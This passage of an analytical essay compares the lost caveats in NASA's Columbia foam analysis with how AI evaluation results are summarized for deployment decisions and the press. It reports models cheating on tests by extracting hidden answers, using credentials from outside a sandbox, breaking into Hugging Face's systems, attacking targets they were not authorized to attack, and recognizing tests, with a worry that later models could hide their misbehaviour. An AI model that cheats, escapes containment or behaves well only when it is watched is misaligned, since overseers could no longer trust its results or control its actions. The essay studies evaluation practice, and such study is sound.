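The gap also mattered more to managers than to the engineers, because managers could do more about it. The engineers had already asked for pictures and believed the refusal was final, so the warning could no longer change what they did. Managers who heard it could have ordered pictures or called the experienced Crater users in Huntington Beach. Pictures would have helped even though the warning was about tiles, because they would also have covered the leading edge.

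The managers probably would not have done either. On 22 January, Ham asked by e-mail whether NASA could say that foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, answered "NO" in capitals and named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. The Board remarks that the key managers "were asking the right question and admitting the danger", yet they did little to follow it up. A summarizer who had watched this might reasonably have predicted that one more warning would change nothing. The warning could still be relevant, because the test depends on what the best action would be, even if the person who hears the warning chooses badly.

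### Who can judge what is relevant

To apply the test, a summarizer needs to know which decisions are still open and what each option would achieve. The analyst usually knows the model's limits but not the options. The executive knows more about the options but can't weigh a limit that nobody has mentioned. The summarizer decides what to leave out, but may know only some of the limits and some of the options.

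Columbia's flight shows how leaving out caveats can go wrong. On 23 January, a flight director e-mailed the commander and pilot about the foam strike, only so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was no concern about re-entry. Crew member David Brown had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away, and the Board concluded that he had more footage than he had sent down. The rest might have shown where the foam was missing. Nobody on the ground asked him for it, and the e-mail gave the crew no reason to offer it.

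On 29 January, William Readdy, who headed human space flight at NASA headquarters, accepted a Defense Department offer to photograph the shuttle, but only as a low priority that must not interfere with anything else. He gave it low priority because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The military took no pictures. The team had reached its conclusion to decide whether the flight should change its plans, but Readdy used it to decide whether to look for damage. For that decision, the caveats McCormack had left out were the most important part of the analysis. The minutes of the 24 January meeting did not mention the foam, so they would not have helped him.

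McCormack could not have foreseen Readdy's decision. The case for leaving caveats out is strongest when a summary is used for one known decision and then discarded, which rarely happens to conclusions in a large organization. Giving the analyst the final say instead would bring back the stock caveats, because few analysts think their own doubts are irrelevant.

The decision-maker has the best claim to judge whether a caveat matters, provided she knows there is one. In that meeting McCormack could have asked Ham which decisions were still open, and Ham could have asked him how different the foam was from anything in the tests. The Board thought the lack of any discussion of assumptions should have prompted managers to probe further.

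## How an AI evaluation result reaches a deployment decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These policies show roughly who passes a test result to whom. The chain resembles the one at NASA, where specialists run tests, reviewers give advice and a few executives decide. One difference is that the AI developer also writes a public account, the system card, which is the source of most of what outsiders know about the tests.

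### Who tests, advises and decides

The developer's own staff run most of the tests, and outside evaluators often run some before release. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with looser and stricter safeguards, respectively. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside groups had tested the model: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and the nonprofit METR.

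Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, running more tests, or strengthening protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

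Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

A Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. In a February 2025 post on an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that staff would write a safety case, an argument that they had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and that a "corporate governance body" had to approve it before general release. That September, Google DeepMind added that its assessments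 include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk called the new governance section thin and wrote that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for Risk Reports and includes procedures for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing them. The company also publishes system cards for individual models. Under the October 2024 version, staff compiled a Capability Report, which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer used to decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

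The public usually gets the results on the day of release or later. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day the company announced the model. METR's review of part of the August Risk Report, which assessed the models of 15 July, came out on 5 November. OpenAI moved much faster with Astra, which it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

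### Caveats on AI tests

AI test results need caveats that NASA's foam analysis did not. Developers can change a model between the test and the release, a better prompt can improve the model's performance, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The examples in this table are invented.

| Caveat | Example | What a reader who misses it may think |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | "We used one simple prompt and no extra training." | The model is less capable than it is |
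| Limited access or time | "We had the model for five days and could not see its reasoning." | The evaluators would have found any serious problem |
| A particular harness | "The model could run code but could not browse the web." | The score holds with any set of tools |
| An earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) | "We tested a version from three weeks before release." | The score belongs to the released model |
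| Safeguards switched off | "We removed the filters that block dangerous requests." | The public product is more dangerous than it is |
| Signs that the model recognized the test | "In some transcripts, the model wrote that this looked like a test." | The model will behave as well in ordinary use |
| Contaminated questions | "Some of the answers were in the training data." | The model can solve new problems of this kind |
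| A wide statistical interval | "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts." | The success rate is 30%, when it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% |

The interval is an error bar, and most of the other caveats are domain warnings.

Losing one of these caveats can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, carrying out tasks in a coding tool or on a computer. It refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so a reader who misses this may think the product is more likely to help criminals than it is. But the tests without safeguards are more relevant to someone worried about users who get around them.

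Whether a finding about an earlier checkpoint applies to the released model depends on the finding. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the system card at length, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. METR thought it unlikely that this version could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. That finding carries over, since a weaker model is even less likely to do so. METR also found the early version "a substantial step above" the previous model, Fable 5.1, but this may not be true of the released one.

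Test recognition can cast doubt on good results in particular. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% may not carry over to real use.

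### Why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can"

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. The two possible answers make very different claims:

- "It can" means that at least one way of using the model succeeds.
- "It cannot" means that every way of using it fails.

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of failures proves that it can't, because evaluators try only some prompts, tools and amounts of time. A finding that a model cannot do something is therefore always an extrapolation from the methods tried to those not tried, and how far it can be trusted depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities.

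Part of the problem is chance. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. A determined user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator can reduce this problem by making more attempts.

More attempts don't help if the method is poor. Suppose that better instructions and tools would raise a model's success rate from 1% to 30%. An evaluator who repeats the weak prompt ten thousand times will get a very precise estimate of 1%.

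A developer that places a model below a capability threshold is claiming that the model lacks some ability, so threshold decisions depend heavily on "cannot" findings. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. That wording is careful, but the Debris Assessment Team's was too, and a manager still turned it into "no catastrophic damage". OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "cannot rule out", is harder to misread in that way. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, whereas NASA's managers asked for proof of danger.

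Nobody can prove that a model cannot do something, and a company that waited for proof would never release anything, but evaluators can say how hard they tried. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic said were not necessarily due to the model's capability but to particular products and tools. The low scores may partly reflect the harness.

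Findings that a model can do something also need caveats. The model may have solved a contaminated problem from memory, or broken into a test network that nobody was defending. Evaluators can examine a successful attempt to investigate whether it was genuine and would carry over to real targets, but when a model fails, they have nothing similar to examine.

### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this context evaluators put in writing. They reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and drew up a template, the audit card, that lists what a report should explain. They then scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, written by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. Each item got 2 if the report covered it comprehensively, 1 if minimally and 0 if not at all.

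| Item in the template | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the findings | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review of the work and ways to correct it | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
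| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Limitations got the highest score and access one of the lowest, even though limited access is itself a limitation. This seems to be because most reports acknowledged limits in general terms. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 discussed limitations, usually without connecting them to a particular choice of method, and only seven specified the resources that the evaluators had. In its system card for o1, for example, OpenAI discussed limits on what it had tested, such as classified information, but no substantial limits of its procedures. The report on Aya, a model from Cohere, had much more detail on the weaknesses of its prompts and tools.

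Scores varied even within one company. Average scores for four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is unable or unwilling to write a fuller report. Evaluators also got little guidance. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found only two that called for details of access and resources, neither of which was among the six company policies.

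In interviews, ten people who design evaluations, write reports or work on policy explained why the details go missing. The reasons included lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. Interviewees also said that outside evaluators get access only if the developer agrees, and that careful testing competes with commercial pressure to release quickly. Policymakers have little time and often read the reports only at a high level. The main readers are other evaluators. If that is still true, a caveat deep in a report mainly reaches people who already know such caveats exist.

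The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the work. For example, a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The sample is small and its newest report dates from February 2025, so the averages may not describe the much longer system cards of late 2026. Staufer and colleagues add that filling in an audit card takes time that small teams may need for testing.

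### One threshold in two system cards

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One criterion is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Because the threshold has an explicit number, readers can compare the estimate in the body of a card with what the summary reports.

In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that the model is "far from substituting" for its researchers, that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", and that external testing was consistent with this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The summary keeps the qualifications "sustained" and "AI-attributable" but omits this estimate, so a reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic was far below the 2× threshold or close to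 it.

The omission became more important as the estimate rose. It was about 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, and 1.88 in the card for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2, which the company introduced with "we believe": its own use of the model was not doubling the overall pace of its AI research. The body of the card contains several reasons for doubt:

- The 95% interval around the estimate runs from 1.62 to 2.28.
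- When the analysis was repeated 100 times, 32 of the fits gave 2 or more.
- A change in the slope of the trend now fits the data better than the one-time jump that Anthropic had reported before.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic must treat the model as having reached the threshold because it can't rule that out. The figures support only part of this argument. About two-thirds of the fits are below 2, so "we believe" is a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. But the same figures would have led to the opposite decision under the standard OpenAI applied to Astra, which was whether the company could rule the capability out. The decision depends on the burden of proof as well as the measurements, and a summary that gives only the decision leaves out both.

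According to Mowshowitz, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a certain acceleration, and the company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models. This doesn't contradict the card, whose verdict was about what one model was doing at the time. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that the company was still below the threshold.

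METR had raised a similar doubt about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It noted that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real progress, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. A statistical interval doesn't account for these doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

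A caveat can drop out between one summary and the next even when the verdict stays the same. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, three weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that the risk "remains" low and refers to the August Risk Report. This is a reasonable way to shorten a text, since the reference is accurate and anyone can look it up. It is also uncertainty absorption, because a reader who starts with Opus 5.5 learns the conclusion but not that Anthropic had recently become less sure of it.

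### Boundaries without numbers

One explanation for vague caveats on AI tests is that the limits of the tests can't be measured. With Crater, anyone could compare 3 cubic inches with 1,920, but there is no similar scale for comparing a laboratory test with everything that millions of people will do with a model. On this argument, evaluators write that results "may not generalize" because they can't be more exact.

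The argument has some force, because users differ from evaluators in their prompts, tools, patience and purposes, and nobody knows how to combine these differences into a single measure. Mowshowitz points to the same difficulty in the thresholds for biology and cyber capabilities. Scores rise with each model, Anthropic concludes that they are not yet high enough, and he asks what score would have been high enough. By contrast, the AI research threshold is a number, so outsiders can argue about whether 1.88 is too close to 2.

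But evaluators could often give a number for at least part of the gap. They know how many attempts they made, how long they had the model and how long its tasks would take a person. In the biology exercise, most participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Someone trying to make a weapon could work on it full-time for six months, about 65 times as long as a team given 16 hours. An evaluator could write, "We tested for 16 hours, and an attacker could have a thousand," which is as concrete as the comparison on Boeing's slide.

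A category can also specify where a result applies. METR called the early version of Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks", those whose results are easy to check. The phrase is a precise warning about domain, but a summarizer could easily cut it. An evaluator could also list the events that would make a result out of date, such as further training of the model or a change in its tools. Staufer and colleagues call these obsolescence criteria, and none of the 20 reports had any.

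In its model announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it has broadened its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Readers can learn something about the tests' coverage from that list, but the caveat is boilerplate that would fit any test of any model. Anthropic could have named a specific limit in about the same number of words.

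The warning about Crater was also lost, even though the slide gave both volumes. The most important gap, between the ice in the leading-edge tests and the foam in flight, had no simple number. A domain warning without a number is harder to write and probably easier to drop, but the Columbia case suggests that including a number is not enough to preserve the warning.

### The briefing that outsiders can't see

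Developers rarely publish the internal reports and briefings that executives receive before a deployment decision, so outsiders usually can't find out how long the executives spent on the results, which caveats they heard, or whether they asked about elicitation. Outsiders can read the policy to learn who should advise whom, and the system card to learn what the company told the public.

Investigators could describe the Columbia handoff in such detail because they obtained the slides, e-mails and recordings after seven people had died. Reviewers of AI companies work with much less evidence, even when they have unusual access. According to Infobae, the review behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lasted from 12 August to 29 October and included internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information,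 and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it described the important redactions in general terms.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold the evidence on what causes the speed-up, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of the caveats that executives saw, since many of these, such as "we had five days", would not help a competitor.

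METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A careful system card would show that somebody in the company knew about such doubts, but not that the people who approved the release did. The approvers may have heard more than the public, as Tony Blair had before the Iraq dossier, or less, if someone summarized a long report for a short meeting. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. To show whether the approvers knew about the doubts, it would have to include what they read.

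## Four AI evaluation results, from the evaluator's report to the headline

Outsiders can't attend the meetings where executives approve a release, but they can trace a caveat through published texts. In the four cases below, all from 2026, evaluators stated the limits of a test, and developers, journalists or other researchers then retold the result. These are hand-picked cases in which the caveat mattered, so they show how caveats get lost or kept, but not how often.

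### Three time horizons for one model

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. Length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent can work unattended.

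In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
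|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not replace that warning, because it assumes that cheating counts as failure.

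METR had already explained in March that its results depend more on the analyst's choices as models solve more of its tasks. It gave the example of a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Three months later, a single choice about how to treat cheating changed the result by a factor of 24.

Although the caveat invalidated the measurement, METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It based its judgment partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said their review had not changed its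 conclusions, but that readers should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes METR's test in one paragraph, which OpenAI labels as its own summary and links to the original. OpenAI kept the main caveat that the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, and that METR did not consider it robust. It left out all three figures and did not mention its right to approve METR's post. It added the interpretation that the cheating "may reflect improved instruction following" and training meant to make the model more persistent.

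Without the figures, readers can't tell how much the estimates differ, because "not robust" could describe a difference of a tenth or a 24-fold one. Including them has a drawback, since a reader who sees "11.3 hours" will probably remember it and forget that METR didn't trust it. The more serious omission is a warning about future models. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI had evidently been able to catch it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Without that warning, a reader of the next system card could take a drop in cheating as simply good news.

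Journalists kept the caveat. The headlines included eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance figures barely usable, and R&D World, a trade magazine, reported all three figures with the huge interval. Transformer compared METR's problem to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The caveat was easy to keep because a model that cheats makes a more interesting story than one with a horizon of 11.3 hours, and the journalists had no stake in a clean score.

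### What later users did with the time horizon

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, fits a trend line to METR's horizons. Its method turns one of METR's caveats into a rule to omit any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, so researchers don't have to remember the warning. But the rule depends only on the horizon figure. METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, so a researcher who applied the rule mechanically would keep a model that METR says it could not measure.

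The paper then extends the line to tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and plainly calls the resulting dates an extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that such a line is weak because the longest tasks available take people about 30 hours, and nothing guarantees that longer tasks will follow the same roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty. An analyst who fits the machine's output at efforts up to 4 and predicts it at 40 has the same problem.

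Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extend METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can handle in practice, because the chart comes from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He adds that METR understands this gap and is working on it. On his account, the forecasters who relied on the chart did not take its limits seriously enough, while the people who made it did, which is close to MacKenzie's certainty trough.

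In the title of METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities models need for AI research were "getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The Review also said that readers had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complicated.

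Readers may misinterpret time horizons too. Faisal (2026) takes his figures from another outlet, The Information. His headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, continues "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test". It keeps the caveat that models do worse on work requiring judgement, but omits the success rate, without which a time horizon means nothing. "Can now finish" also sounds like a promise. The caveat about judgement survived because it was a separate finding, while the success rate looks like a technicality because it is only part of the definition.

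Coverage of METR's November report on Anthropic gradually dropped the report's caveats. Infobae's headline said Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, but its first sentence said "almost" twice. The article gave METR's range. It also reported that Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and that METR considered this very weak evidence. Two weeks later, Newsroom America mentioned the study in one sentence, which described it as heavily redacted and claiming that AI "might" be speeding up progress by a factor of two. It left out the range.

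### Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI agent must figure out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize built it to study the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for the model in two harnesses.

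The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

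| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize explained that the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own tools. It called Astra's results a major milestone but added that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it released the test, ARC Prize had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

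Even this careful text leaves a caveat out of its summary. According to the body, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. The summary repeats the 96% without naming the harness, although the bullet point just above it names both harnesses for the main score. The writers knew the distinction well, and no manager or rival was involved.

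OpenAI's launch post opens by claiming that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. The opening paragraph doesn't mention a harness. Further down, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and a meaningful step change, and cites the 96% figure. The quotation includes neither the harness nor the refusal to call the model AGI.

OpenAI's Japanese translation of the post introduced another error. In the English version, "we" means ARC Prize, so the praise comes from an independent tester. In the Japanese version, Kamradt calls Astra the best model that OpenAI has ever tested. That version also credits the human baseline to OpenAI, though ARC Prize established it by testing about 500 members of the public. The translator presumably misread who "we" was. Japanese readers get the correct numbers but can't tell that an outside body produced them.

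OpenAI had a reason to prefer the adapter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when its reasoning carried over between requests and long conversations were compressed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. If customers can use these settings, a score without them understates what they will get, and the 62.7% needs a caveat about weak elicitation. Other companies' models benefit from better harnesses too. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

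The 99.9% score is a fair answer to one question, but people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold improvement rather than a nearly thirteenfold one. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had printed the 99.9% and the 7.8% together "without the harness caveat", and that a follow-up had described human parity on the same basis.

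Lack of space doesn't explain the omission. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gave both results in its headline on launch day. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, gave both scores and their costs in one sentence. Reluctance to share unwelcome news better explains OpenAI's omission, since the caveat would have weakened its opening claim. Loss of detail in relaying the result better explains The Next Web's, since it had no interest in flattering OpenAI and corrected itself once it looked at the evaluator's table.

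The 99.9% figure also needs the caveat that it is the best score from six settings. According to The Next Web, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which is the adapter score at maximum effort, while 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced the result for Astra's strongest setting with its best result, though the difference is tiny.

According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found that five other metrics had changed after publication. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness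 and grading are still changing. Whatever the reason for the changes, a journalist working from the draft and one working from the live post could both quote OpenAI accurately and report different scores.

The name "Astra" has since become ambiguous too. By early December, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent but less useful in many ways. A claim that "Astra" scored 99.9% is now unclear without both the model version and the harness.

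### A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

Developers often use written tests to judge whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory instead. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet, and counted how many completed a series of laboratory tasks.

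On this main measure, 5.2% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or four people against five in groups of about 76. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the language-model group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been significant by the usual standard.

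After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that language models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. An analysis designed after the results are known is weaker evidence than one planned in advance, because researchers can analyze the data in many ways and may settle on one that shows an effect.

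A hurried reader could summarize this trial in two opposite ways. "Chatbots don't help novices in the lab" turns a failure to find a difference into a finding of no difference, as Ham did with the foam analysis. "Chatbots make novices 40% more successful" keeps the estimate but leaves out the interval. Someone could write either version without a motive to distort the result, but readers who already worried about AI would probably choose a different version from those who didn't, as participants in the triclosan chains did.

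The most important domain warning is the date of the models. The researchers put "Mid-2025" in the title, so a citation that gives the title includes the warning. Someone who mentions only "a 2026 trial" gives the correct year but implies that the participants used 2026 models.

This still seems to be the only randomized laboratory trial of its kind, so people who want experimental evidence about a newer model will be tempted to cite it. Its finding of no significant difference is especially risky to apply to newer models, because they are more capable and people have had more practice with them. OpenAI treated the question as open. Five months after the trial came out, it classified all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biological and chemical risk in their system card. It could do so as a precaution, without waiting for a trial to show that they help novices.

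### Astra in simulation

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra. The tests ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off. In some runs the model attacked simulated systems that its instructions did not cover, and it did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each of these conditions limits how far the result applies to the public product. The Next Web kept them in its report, and its headline included both "simulated" and "in UK government tests", without which "attacks" would have described a crime.

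OpenAI's launch post, nearly four weeks earlier, had given the opposite impression. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be true, because OpenAI designed its test around a known failure, and Astra may have improved in situations like that one but not in others.

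A 0% result looks more final than any other, so readers especially need the details behind it, and OpenAI leaves some out of the sentence that reports it. OpenAI says that Sol was "without production safeguards" but not whether Astra was too. It also doesn't give the number of attempts there. If Astra had made 50 attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

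OpenAI was reporting its own test, not AISI's, so this isn't a clear case of a lost caveat. In an earlier example, the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI did report AISI's findings. It included AISI's judgement that Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access and instructions to do so, and kept the warning that the test environments were much simpler and smaller than real ones. For a separate set of sabotage tests, OpenAI also kept AISI's warnings that coverage was limited and that the model sometimes recognized the test.

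The danger is greater at the front of the card, where OpenAI lists six main points. One is that the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. A journalist who thought "hardened" was jargon could drop it and make the sentence badly misleading, because in AISI's test Sol completed a long simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts.

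### The four results side by side

| Result | Evaluator's caveat | Developer's version | News and later use | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | No figure is "robust" | OpenAI kept the warning and dropped the figures | eWeek, Transformer, The Decoder and R&D World kept it | Partly a justified omission |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Scores for two harnesses; "not claiming that it is AGI" | OpenAI opened with 99.9% and no harness | The Next Web dropped the harness, then corrected itself; Buntz and Willison kept it | Unwelcome news for OpenAI, relaying for The Next Web |
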